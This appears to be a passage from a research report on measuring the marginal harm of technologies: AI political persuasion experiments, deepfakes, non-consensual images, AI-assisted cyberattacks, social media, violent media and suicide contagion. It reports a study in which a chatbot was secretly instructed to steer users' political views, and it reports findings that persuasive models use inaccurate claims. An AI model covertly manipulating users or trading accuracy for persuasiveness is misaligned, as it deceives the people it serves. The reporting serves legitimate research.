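Participants also rejected real footage. Half of Republicans but only 20 percent of Democrats believed a genuine clip of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. If people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Comparing one fake with another can't measure this possible spillover from deepfakes. Partisans might have rejected the Obama clip anyway, so researchers would need to compare participants with people who had no reason to suspect a deepfake.

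### Conversation against a written message

A chatbot can answer a reader's objections, which a leaflet can't. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how much this adds, with 76,977 British adults. Some participants read a 200-word argument that a model had written, and others discussed the issue with the model. On a 100-point scale of agreement, conversation moved people 2.94 points (41 percent) further than the written message with GPT-4o, and 3.60 points (52 percent) further with GPT-4.5. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so part of the gain may come from the extra time and material.

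Both sides of that comparison used AI. To learn what AI adds, researchers have to compare it with the people a campaign could otherwise employ, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) does. In live text chats, 6,923 people talked with either a recent model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, or a human persuader, without being told which. In most groups of human persuaders, the best could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader shifted people's opinions, compared with a chat about something non-political, and how much further the models shifted them.

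| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They still lost after coaching in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

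The team then limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, which meant about 55 words a message instead of 294 and a wait of about a minute and a half. The models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12, so the models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much information they can deliver. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

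The newest models are therefore more persuasive than people in conversation, though perhaps not in written messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives effects of 9 points for AI and 8 for humans in an earlier comparison of written messages on policy issues, with 25,982 participants. GPT-3 had also roughly matched real propaganda. In a typed conversation, however, a 2026 model's effect is at least four points larger than even a world-class debater could achieve.

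The advantage also held for small sums of real money. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, people who talked with professional fundraisers gave Save the Children 6.6 pence more of a £1 bonus, and people who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human fundraisers' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead was down to 1.5 points. Neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The later figures are a better starting point for estimating the harm to an election several months away.

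Persuasion is also only a proxy for harm. As Tappin argues, a chatbot that changes votes using accurate facts and sound arguments isn't obviously doing damage, while ordinary political advertising is full of spin. But in the 2025 experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence made it more persuasive and reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A study meant to measure harm should count false beliefs as well as changed minds.

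### From one item to a whole campaign

All these experiments guarantee that the participant sees the material. Outside them, the total effect depends on how many people do. Write n₁ for the number of times people see such material when AI is available and e₁ for the average effect each time, and n₀ and e₀ for the same quantities without AI. If the effects simply add up:

added effect = n₁e₁ − n₀e₀

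Suppose a propaganda site gets a million views a year and changes the minds of 2 readers in every 1,000, or 2,000 people. It then uses AI to publish ten times as many articles, each as persuasive as the old ones. If all the new articles find new readers, the site changes 20,000 minds a year, of which AI has added 18,000. If readers have little extra time for propaganda and views rise by only a fifth, AI has added 400. An experiment comparing one old article with one new article would show no difference in either case.

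At least one real site has followed the first part of this example. Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, reports on a study of a Russian-backed site that published considerably more after it began using AI tools, while its articles remained as persuasive as before. However, publishing more does not necessarily mean reaching a larger audience.

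#### A persuasive chatbot in ordinary use

Conversely, each conversation can have a large effect while hardly any take place. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue quietly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when there was a natural opening in the conversation. Other users kept the unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

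Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Effects of these sizes would shift a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The control group also had a chatbot, so the smaller figure measures the added effect of the secret instruction, not the overall effect of chatbots on political opinion.

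Part of the reason is that basic income rarely came up. The researchers chose the subject because it relates to jobs and money, and they added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, since the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among people who received the argument because of the instruction. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

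A determined company could go further by training a model to persuade, instead of just instructing it to, or by making it argue more forcefully. But users noticed even the mild version. They rated the chatbot as more biased and said they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A shift of one percentage point among 20 million voters would still be 200,000 votes, although the experiment's interval for that shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect may be zero.

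#### Tailoring the message

In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring AI messages to each reader made them more persuasive by an average of 0.43 points, and no tailoring method added more than one point. The models were given information about participants' attitudes and, in some versions, their age, sex and politics.

A different technique worked better, at least for openly available models. The team trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used that reply each time. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, similar to one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore get much of the benefit without a leading company's model or permission.

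### Whether demand limits misinformation

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because the supply of false stories was never what limited their spread. False stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small, very active group consumed most of them, and its members differed from other users in their distrust of institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to false stories. People who want a false story that supports their side can already find one, and using AI to write more doesn't increase the amount of attention people have.

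They applied similar reasoning to quality and targeting. If most people hardly see misinformation, they will hardly notice when it improves. AI can also improve reliable news, which people see far more often. They estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance towards misinformation. Targeting is expensive mainly because of the cost of reaching people, which AI that writes text does not reduce.

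This argument is strongest for false news articles in wealthy democracies, where most of its evidence comes from. It is weaker for the small group of people who do consume misinformation, who could still do harm if AI made them more extreme. In 2023 Simon and colleagues set aside chatbots that form relationships with people and then mislead them, calling the possibility entirely speculative. It is less speculative now, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters, so some voters meet a persuasive chatbot without looking for one.

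#### The 78 deepfakes of 2024

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested the supply argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every example in Wired magazine's database of AI-made political content from elections in 2024. Half of the examples were not meant to deceive anyone. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. According to Reason, the estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

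The best-known deepfake of that year was a robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire residents to skip the state's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1. A human impersonator would have cost more, but the difference is trivial for a political consultant who can pay to call thousands of homes.

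The review shows that people could have made these fakes without AI, but not that they would have. A few hundred dollars and the trouble of finding an accomplice may deter a teenager or a lone activist, and an accomplice can refuse or tell someone. AI also saves more money as the number of fakes grows, because a thousand different fakes at $300 each would cost $300,000 without it. The database contains only examples that someone noticed and identified as AI, so it may be missing successful deceptions.

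#### Later evidence and replies

Most of the later evidence so far supports the sceptics about elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in 2024. The small audiences for deepfakes in Canada in 2025 fit that conclusion, as do Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. However, these are small shares of a large number of conversations, and a company that wanted to influence an election would need only some of them.

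Other researchers accept that 2024 passed without disaster but question the sceptics' explanation. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives less weight than the sceptics do to the cost and quality of fakes. It reports that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because deceiving people carries legal and reputational risks. The explanation matters for forecasts because fear for their reputation may restrain domestic campaigns but would do little to restrain anonymous accounts or foreign agencies.

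*Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) warns against mistaking the relatively calm elections of 2024 for stability. The assumption that production gets cheaper while distribution stays fixed may also be out of date. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026) notes that opportunities to distribute synthetic content have expanded too.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) probably offers the best reconciliation. It predicts that most people will go on reading little political news and that lasting persuasion will remain difficult. It expects the largest effects to come from giving groups with few resources the means to produce content and monitor people, and from governments that build their preferred narratives into the models. AI may mostly replace existing work in a state that already employs hundreds of propagandists,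 but for a group that could not previously afford any, n₀ is close to zero, so almost everything it produces is added.

### Sexual images made without consent

None of these arguments for a small marginal harm applies to faked sexual pictures of real people, because the harm doesn't depend on persuading an audience. A woman whose colleagues pass around such a picture may be humiliated even if all of them know it is fake, and a blackmailer only has to threaten to send it. An experiment might correctly find that viewers think an AI-made picture is just as convincing as a skilled Photoshop forgery, but that would reveal almost nothing about the added harm.

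The added harm depends on how many more people make such pictures, and of whom. Suppose 1,000 people would make a sexual picture of someone they know if it took a minute, but only 20 have the skill and patience to do it with an image editor. A free app that needs no skill then adds 980 offenders and, if each targets one person, 980 victims. The other 20 may switch to the app, and their pictures are substitution unless they now make more of them.

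The argument about demand also fails for sexual pictures of particular people. A partisan who can't find one false story will settle for another, but someone who wants a sexual picture of a particular classmate has no existing ones to choose from. This is why Kapoor and colleagues count such pictures as a new risk. Even Simon, Altay and Mercier, who argue that the alarm about misinformation is excessive, worry that this alarm distracts from non-consensual pornography, which disproportionately harms women.

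Volume does further damage with sexual images of children, because investigators who can't tell a generated picture from a photograph may spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist instead of a real one. Realistic computer-generated images made up under 1 percent of the material in the forum study that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, but that share is not an estimate of marginal harm. All of those images are additional if none would otherwise have existed, but their number overstates the addition if some users turned to them in place of other images.

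Police forces and child-protection organisations need counts of reports, files and identified victims to plan their work, but these counts are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without AI. A single picture can generate a thousand reports if it is shared a thousand times, and none if it stays on one phone. Reports also rise when a platform installs better detection software or a new law requires it to report more. A tally of AI-made pictures doesn't measure how many of the same offenders would otherwise have used an image editor or done nothing. To estimate that, an agency would need to count faked sexual pictures made by any method, starting before the AI apps appeared, and to record how many different victims and first-time offenders there were as well as how many files.

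## Reading population data after a release

Trials measure a technology's effects on the people who take part. Once the technology has spread, researchers can also look for its effects in police records, health surveys and fraud reports. These sources cover whole populations and often count the harm itself instead of a proxy, but they don't show what would have happened without the technology.

A rise in harm after a release is weak evidence that the release caused it. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin note in *Social Media and Mental Health* that the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a recent major depressive episode grew by 83 percent between 2008 and 2018. Social media spread over the same decade, but so did smartphones, and young people may also have become more willing to report depression. An unrelated improvement can also hide harm caused by a release. If a new model adds 40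 frauds in a year when better bank checks prevent 60, the total falls.

### Designs that do better

Companies sometimes release a product in some places before others. Suppose 20 percent of students at one college are depressed before an app arrives and 26 percent afterwards. At a second college, which doesn't have the app yet, the figure rises from 24 to 27 percent over the same period. Looking only at the first college suggests that the app added six percentage points. Comparing the two colleges afterwards suggests that it did some good. Subtracting one college's rise from the other's gives a better estimate:

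(26 − 20) − (27 − 24) = 3 percentage points

Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. A sudden ban or outage allows a similar calculation in reverse, because people lose access to a product and may later regain it. Both kinds of study are natural experiments, in which an outside event takes the place of random assignment. If a product reached everyone at once and stayed available, researchers usually have to compare heavy users with light users or non-users.

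| Design | Main assumption | Ways to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release | Without the product, harm would have changed by the same amount in both places ("parallel trends") | Check that the places moved together in earlier years; repeat the analysis with a false release date |
| Ban or outage | Nothing else changed at that moment, users did not switch to a similar product, and the effect wears off quickly | Check that harm returns when the product does; measure the use of rival products |
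| Exposed and unexposed people | The groups would have suffered equally if neither had used the product | Compare them before anyone used it; check whether next year's use "predicts" this year's harm |

Researchers can also check an outcome that the product can't affect. If a chatbot outage seems to reduce car theft as much as online fraud, something else was probably responsible. Passing such tests doesn't prove that two places would have kept following the same trend without the release, because trends that matched for years can still diverge for an unrelated reason just after it.

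### Violent films and assaults

On some weekends 12 million Americans see a strongly violent film, and on others almost nobody does, depending on what studios have released. In *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, Dahl and DellaVigna (2008) used this variation to study assaults from 1995 to 2004. They estimated daily audiences from box-office figures and a website's violence ratings, then compared these with police reports, adjusting for season, holidays and weather.

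Assaults fell when violent films were popular. For each million people watching a strongly violent film, there were 1.3 percent fewer assaults between 6 p.m. and midnight and 1.9 percent fewer between midnight and 6 a.m. Mildly violent films such as *Spider-Man* had similar effects. Non-violent films had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

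Rain could produce the same pattern by filling cinemas and emptying the streets. Dahl and DellaVigna therefore replaced each film's actual audience with a prediction based on its audience the following weekend. Audiences shrink at a fairly regular rate, so the prediction reflects a film's popularity but not the weather that day. With this change, the estimated fall in assaults was larger. They also replaced each date's audience figures with those for the same date in another year when it fell on the same day of the week. If the season explained the result, these substitute figures should have predicted assaults too, but they did not. Assaults also did not rise in the following three weeks, so the films had not merely postponed them.

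The simplest explanation is that people can't easily assault anyone while watching a film. Most American cinemas also served no alcohol, which may be why the effect lasted into the night. The effect was about 1.5 times as large for assaults involving alcohol or drugs as for other assaults.

This explanation holds only if violent people are unusually likely to watch violent films. A million viewers are about one in 300 Americans, and a trip to the cinema takes up about half the evening, so if the audience were no more violent than anyone else, assaults would fall by only about 0.17 percent. For assaults to fall by 1.3 percent, violent people would have to be more than seven times as common in the audience as in the population. In spending diaries, single young men were only about three times as common in the audience as in the population. Dahl and DellaVigna think that differences among young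 men could account for the rest of the gap, which is plausible, but they could not measure those differences.

### How both results can be true

The finding can be consistent with laboratory experiments in which people behave more aggressively after a violent clip than after a non-violent one, because the two kinds of study compare violent films with different things. Suppose a group of young men would commit two assaults after a non-violent film, three after a violent one and six after a night in bars. A laboratory experiment would compare the two films and find that the violent one increases assaults by half, while a study of crime records would mostly compare the violent film with the night in bars and find that it halves them.

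Dahl and DellaVigna saw a hint of the laboratory effect in their data. Strongly violent films attract more young men than mildly violent ones, so they should have prevented more assaults after midnight, but they prevented slightly fewer (1.9 percent per million viewers, compared with 2.1 percent). The difference is so small that it is only suggestive.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A law against violent films would send some of the audience to bars, so the crime records are the better guide to its immediate effect. The laboratory result is more useful for deciding whether to show a violent trailer during a family programme, because the family will be watching television either way. Neither study shows how watching violent films for years affects a person.

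The evidence on games is less consistent. *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime* (Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward, 2011) compared weekly game sales with crime over four years. It used professional review scores to isolate sales due to a game's quality, assuming that reviews affect crime only through sales. A 10 percent increase in sales was associated with up to 0.1 percent less crime for intensely violent games and up to 0.25 percent less for other games. This is consistent with time spent playing greatly reducing crime, and an increase in aggression partly offsetting that reduction. The published version, *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime* (2016), covers more years and is more cautious, reporting no evidence of an increase in crime and "perhaps a decrease". A thesis, *Does video game violence decrease violent crime?*, found that each million extra sales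 of intensely violent games reduced assaults by young men late on weekend evenings by 2.15 percent.

However, *Violent Video Games and Crime* (Impink, Kielty and colleagues, 2020) found that crime rose in the weeks after the release of best-selling violent games, by 8 percent among young people and 2 percent among adults. It did not rise after non-violent releases, or in counties that ban alcohol sales. Timing may be one reason for the disagreement. A cinema audience is occupied for a few known hours, whereas people may play a new game at any time for weeks, often around Christmas, when much else changes. The film result is therefore more convincing than either result about games.

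### Every defensible analysis of the same surveys

Social media researchers have argued about many of the same measurement problems as games researchers. Large surveys ask teenagers dozens of questions about their mood and habits, so a researcher can choose which answers to combine. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried to remove that choice by running every defensible analysis, or a large sample of them, and reporting all the results. Orben describes this method, specification-curve analysis, in a thesis chapter, *Improving Transparency*.

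Orben and Przybylski used two American surveys and one British one, with 355,358 participants in all. The British survey alone allowed 603,979,752 analyses. A researcher could average any combination of its 24 well-being questions for teenagers (almost 17 million combinations) or its 25 questions for carers (almost 34 million), then pair that average with any of six measures of technology use, with or without adjusting for other factors. Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 of these analyses, along with all 41,338 for the American surveys. They ranked the results, took the median, and repeated the process on 500 simulated versions of each survey in which technology use and well-being were unrelated.

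The median association between technology use and well-being was negative in all three surveys, ranging from −0.005 to −0.035 on a scale similar to a correlation. None of the simulations produced a median as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a stronger association with low well-being than technology use did. In one of the American surveys, the association for eating potatoes was nearly as strong as the one for technology use. Orben concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

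This method exposes researchers who report only their most striking result. But it can't make a poor analysis better, and the median gives poor analyses as much weight as good ones. For example, "technology use" included watching television. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) criticised a companion study by Orben and Przybylski for choices that shrank the association. They pointed out that in the study's main dataset, twice as many heavy users of social media as light users were depressed, and that a linear correlation can hide this pattern.

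In 2022 other researchers reran the 2019 analysis on the same surveys and reproduced its results using the original settings. They then analyzed social media separately from television and girls separately from boys, gave each well-being scale equal weight, and stopped adjusting for factors that social media might itself affect. Among girls, the median association with social media use was then between −0.11 and −0.24, stronger than the association between mental health and binge drinking.

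So the dispute is about which analyses are defensible, not whether anyone miscalculated. For example, researchers could adjust for how close children are to their parents. If social media damages that relationship, adjusting for it hides some of the harm. If lonely children turn to social media because they are not close to their parents, failing to adjust makes social media look worse than it is. As with the surveys on violent games, answers from a single point in time can't show which came first, and running millions of analyses doesn't help if they all share that problem.

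### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Braghieri and colleagues were better able to separate cause from effect because Facebook reached colleges at different times. Between its start at Harvard in February 2004 and its opening to the public in September 2006, Facebook admitted colleges gradually, and students needed a college email address to join. The team collected the arrival dates for 775 colleges and combined them with 17 rounds of a national student health survey.

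Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The team estimates that this is equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 percent. The effect grew with longer exposure and was stronger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus.

More selective colleges generally got Facebook earlier, and their students may have had different problems. The calculation removes permanent differences between colleges, but different trends could still bias the result, so the team allowed early and late colleges to follow different straight-line trends. In a separate analysis, they compared students at the same college in the same survey round who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids assuming parallel trends between colleges. These checks make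 the result some of the best evidence that social media has harmed mental health, although it relies on students' own reports and concerns a much simpler Facebook than today's.

As with violent games, an effect that accounts for little of the variation can still matter. If half of all students had Facebook, an effect of 0.085 standard deviations would account for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in mental health. That is below the 0.4 percent that Orben considered probably too small to matter for policy, but the same effect would mean about 20 more depressed students in every 1,000.

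### Paying people to leave

Researchers can also pay randomly chosen people to stop using a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had people deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections. As with the films, the effect depends on what people do instead. These people spent more time socialising with family and friends, but also watching television alone.

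In a larger pair of experiments before the 2020 election, people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.041 (Allcott, Stroud and Tucker, 2025). The control groups also left, but for only one week, so the experiments mainly measured the benefit of staying away longer. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, though the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory.

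In *The Case Against Social Media* (After Babel, 2026), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues argue to an imaginary jury that social media is harmful. They cite a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 experiments in which cutting down on social media substantially reduced symptoms such as depression and anxiety, even though most of the experiments lasted only a week or two. Results vary between experiments. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, young people who restricted social media for just over a week became more satisfied with life but no less depressed. Participants in such experiments know that they have cut down and may expect to feel better, which could inflate the benefits they report.

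Haidt and his colleagues also cite natural experiments in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, in which mental health worsened as fast internet connections spread, especially among young women and girls. These studies avoid the problem of participants' expectations, but fast internet brings games, pornography and films as well as social media. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a review of five years of research, concludes that weak methods still limit what anyone can say about causes.

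### When the control group is affected too

Paying one person to quit an app doesn't show what would happen if everyone quit. Suppose an app raises the distress of every pupil in a school by three points, whether or not they use it, because it spreads gossip and replaces parties. Using it adds one more point. Pupils paid by researchers to quit would improve by only one point, while removing the app from the whole school would improve everyone by up to four. The trial would miss most of the harm because the app still affects both the pupils who quit and those they are compared with.

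A trial could even get the direction of the effect wrong. After Babel argues that a girl who quits Instagram on her own may be worse off because her friends are still there, even if they would all be better off quitting together.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that problems like this make individual trials a poor guide to how social media affects society. They cite an experiment in which Facebook showed users which friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. Similarly, if researchers turn off the recommendation algorithm for one user, that user still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm.

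Leaving a platform may not undo what joining it did. Someone who studies a language with an app for years and then stops for a week will still speak the language, but that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. In an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, people who switched to the algorithmic feed changed their political views, while those who switched away from it did not.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that these problems usually make trials underestimate effects. The Facebook studies fit this pattern, since Facebook's arrival at a whole college had a larger effect (0.085) than individuals quitting Facebook (0.060). But those studies also differ in their participants, period and measures. A null result from a flawed trial is not evidence of a large hidden harm, and the effect on society can also be smaller than the effect on individuals or opposite to it, as it was with violent films.

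One solution is to assign everyone in a friend group, school or town to the same condition. Technology companies have long tested features this way. The method requires many groups, because 30,000 pupils in 30 schools may provide little more information about a school-wide effect than 30 separate observations.

Trials of AI can miss the same kind of spillover. A person without a chatbot can still receive a fraudulent message that a criminal wrote with one, so randomly giving some individuals access reveals little about the harm to victims. Researchers would have to compare whole communities, which is difficult if a company releases a model in most countries on the same day. Outages are more common than staggered releases, but users can switch to a rival, so an outage shows at most what one chatbot adds to a baseline that already includes the others. An outage also doesn't remove what users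 have already learned from the chatbot.

### Counting AI incidents

Without a natural experiment, people often turn to databases that collect AI incidents, many of them from news reports. Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that these databases count harms but not the opportunities for harm. If the count doubles, the systems may have become more dangerous, or twice as many people may be using them. Investigators may also have become better at detecting incidents, or journalists more interested in reporting them.

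Self-driving cars are an exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Nobody knows how many deepfakes exist, and it isn't obvious whether to divide by the number of files, viewers or situations in which a fake could do damage.

Even a good denominator would not be enough to estimate marginal harm. Suppose a medical chatbot injures 200 of its 10 million users one year and 400 of 20 million the next. The rate is unchanged, so the product has probably not become more dangerous, but twice as many people were hurt. As Santoro points out, estimating how much of that harm the chatbot added would require a comparison with patients treated without AI.

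### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). At that pace, a full month would bring about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the spring figure. Many of the breaches are suspected to involve AI.

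The British finding concerns attacks that use AI, so substitution could explain part of it. If criminals who used to work by hand switched to AI agents but attacked no more often, AI-assisted attacks would rise but the total would not. To check this, the centre would need to count all attacks, with or without AI. The centre described the new attacks as familiar in kind but faster, cheaper and more persistent. That suggests volume uplift (more attacks) more than new abilities, but does not show how many attacks are additional.

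The Japanese count covers unauthorised access by any method, so it would not rise just because criminals switched tools. Criminals might have shifted their attacks to Japan from other countries, but attacks elsewhere should then have fallen, and the simultaneous rise in Britain is slight evidence that they did not. Changes in detection and reporting are harder to rule out as causes. A single break-in at a company that stores data for 300 clients could produce 300 reports, so the regulator should group reports that have the same origin.

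It could also compare the dates of the break-ins with the dates of the reports. If companies had simply begun searching their systems more carefully, many of the breaches they found in October would date from months earlier. Reports of lost laptops and misdirected emails would provide another check, because AI attackers don't cause those. If those reports rose as sharply, organisations were probably reporting more of everything. Security researchers can avoid relying on victims' reports by keeping the same decoy servers online, unchanged, and counting the attempts to break in each month.

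Gradual improvement in detection is unlikely to explain an eightfold rise within months, though a new reporting rule or one very large breach could. If the additional attacks are real, investigators still have to connect them to AI, since criminals may have found a valuable software flaw by other means. An AI company could test the connection by shutting down a large batch of resold accounts on a known date. If attacks fell within days, access to that company's models was probably adding to them. If attackers switched to open models and carried on, that access was adding little to what they could already do. Nobody can cut off access to an open model, so researchers would have only its release date to work with, and other models released in the same weeks would make its effect hard to isolate.

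## Measuring a rare outcome: lessons from suicide-contagion research

A front-page story about a suicide also has a known release date. Researchers have spent fifty years trying to separate the effect of such stories from that of other events in the same weeks. Many countries record almost every death and its cause, so these researchers can count the harm itself, which the psychologists who studied games could not. But suicide is rare and, as with violence, nobody could ethically provoke it in an experiment. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing the number of suicides after a story with an estimate of how many would have happened without it.

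### Observed and expected deaths

In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*, the sociologist David Phillips (1974) listed suicides that the *New York Times* had reported on its front page between 1947 and 1967. He then looked up how many Americans died by suicide in the month of each report, or in the following month if the report appeared after the 23rd. To estimate the expected number, he averaged the figures for the same month in the years before and after. For November 1965, the calculation was:

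expected deaths = (1,639 + 1,665) / 2 = 1,652

There were 1,710 suicides that November, 58 more than the average for the Novembers one year before and one year after. Comparing November with other Novembers removes the effect of the season, and averaging a year on each side removes a steady upward or downward trend.

If suicides average 1,652 a month, chance can easily move the count by about 80 in either direction (twice the square root of the average), so an excess of 58 in one month may be due to chance. Phillips therefore counted how often deaths exceeded the expected number, which happened in 26 of 33 cases. If the reports made no difference, the probability of 26 or more rises would be about 1 in 1,500. Random variation is also why this research needs large populations or many stories. In a region with 50 suicides a month, chance can move the count by 14, or 28 percent, which is enough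 to hide a real increase of 13 percent.

Phillips also checked whether the timing of the excess deaths fit the idea that the reports caused them. Deaths were no higher than expected in the month before a report. When a report appeared in the first half of a month, nearly all the excess deaths occurred that month. When it appeared in the second half, about half of them occurred the following month.

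Suicides also rose more when a story received more coverage. The average excess was 25 if the *New York Daily News*, the country's most popular paper, kept the story off its front page. It was 29 if the story ran there for one day, 35 for two days, 83 for three and 198 for four, although the last figure comes from a single story. When a death made the front page in New York but not in Britain's most popular newspaper, suicides usually rose in the United States but not in Britain. Phillips named the phenomenon the Werther effect, after a 1774 novel by Goethe that was rumoured to have led some readers to imitate its hero.

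### Objections to the early studies

Averaging the neighbouring years gives the wrong answer if the year between them was unusual. A recession year between two prosperous ones might have more suicides than expected in every month, so a front-page story that year would appear to have caused some of them. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984), which extended Phillips's data to 1977, raised this possibility because prominent suicides may be more common in years when the economy declines. But a recession year should also raise deaths in the month before a story, and Phillips found no such rise.

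The selection of stories mattered more. In the 1984 re-examination, suicides rose only after the deaths of celebrities. Phillips's sample depended on what newspaper editors considered front-page news, so it mixed film stars with officials few readers had heard of. Averaging over both gives a poor estimate of the effect for either group.

Monthly records also can't show whether deaths rose just before or just after a story. Bollen and Phillips, in *Imitative Suicides*, used daily figures for the United States and found that suicides rose only after television news stories, and that the effect probably lasted no more than ten days. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) examined the week after each of 38 broadcasts. It counted 1,666 teenage suicides, 7 percent more than the 1,555 expected after allowing for the day of the week, the month, holidays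 and yearly trends. The rise was larger when more networks carried the story.

This kind of analysis depends on correct dates. Phillips also reported that suicides in soap operas led to real deaths, but he had taken the plots from newspaper summaries and misdated eight of the 13 events. A more precise analysis found no effect.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knew whether the people who died had seen the story, because death records don't include what someone read or watched. The correlations with the amount and place of coverage make coincidence less likely, but they are still correlations between totals. Before Phillips, another researcher had looked for a fall in suicides in seven cities during newspaper strikes and did not find one. That is weak evidence against contagion, because people could still get news from radio and television.

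### Celebrity deaths and general reporting

By 2020 there were more than 150 studies. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled those that compared deaths before and after non-fictional reports and met its quality criteria. It addressed three questions separately.

| What the media reported | What the studies counted | Rate ratio (95 percent interval) | Studies |
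|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 14 |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 11 |
| Suicide in general, per additional article | All suicides | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 5 |

The first two results typically cover the four weeks after the report. In a country with 1,000 suicides a month, a ratio of 1.13 would mean 130 additional deaths that month. Most of the pooled studies did not report their starting rates, so the team could not calculate an absolute figure. An earlier, smaller meta-analysis estimated an increase of 2.6 deaths per million people in the month after a celebrity's suicide.

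The result for general reporting does not prove that ordinary coverage is harmless. It is a ratio per article, whereas the celebrity figure covers the whole burst of coverage after a death. If each of 50 additional articles multiplied the suicide rate by 1.002, the rate would rise by about 10 percent, though the interval also includes a decrease. These studies usually looked only at the following day or week, and they counted every article that mentioned suicide, including those about prevention. The average effect could therefore be close to zero even if some of the articles were dangerous.

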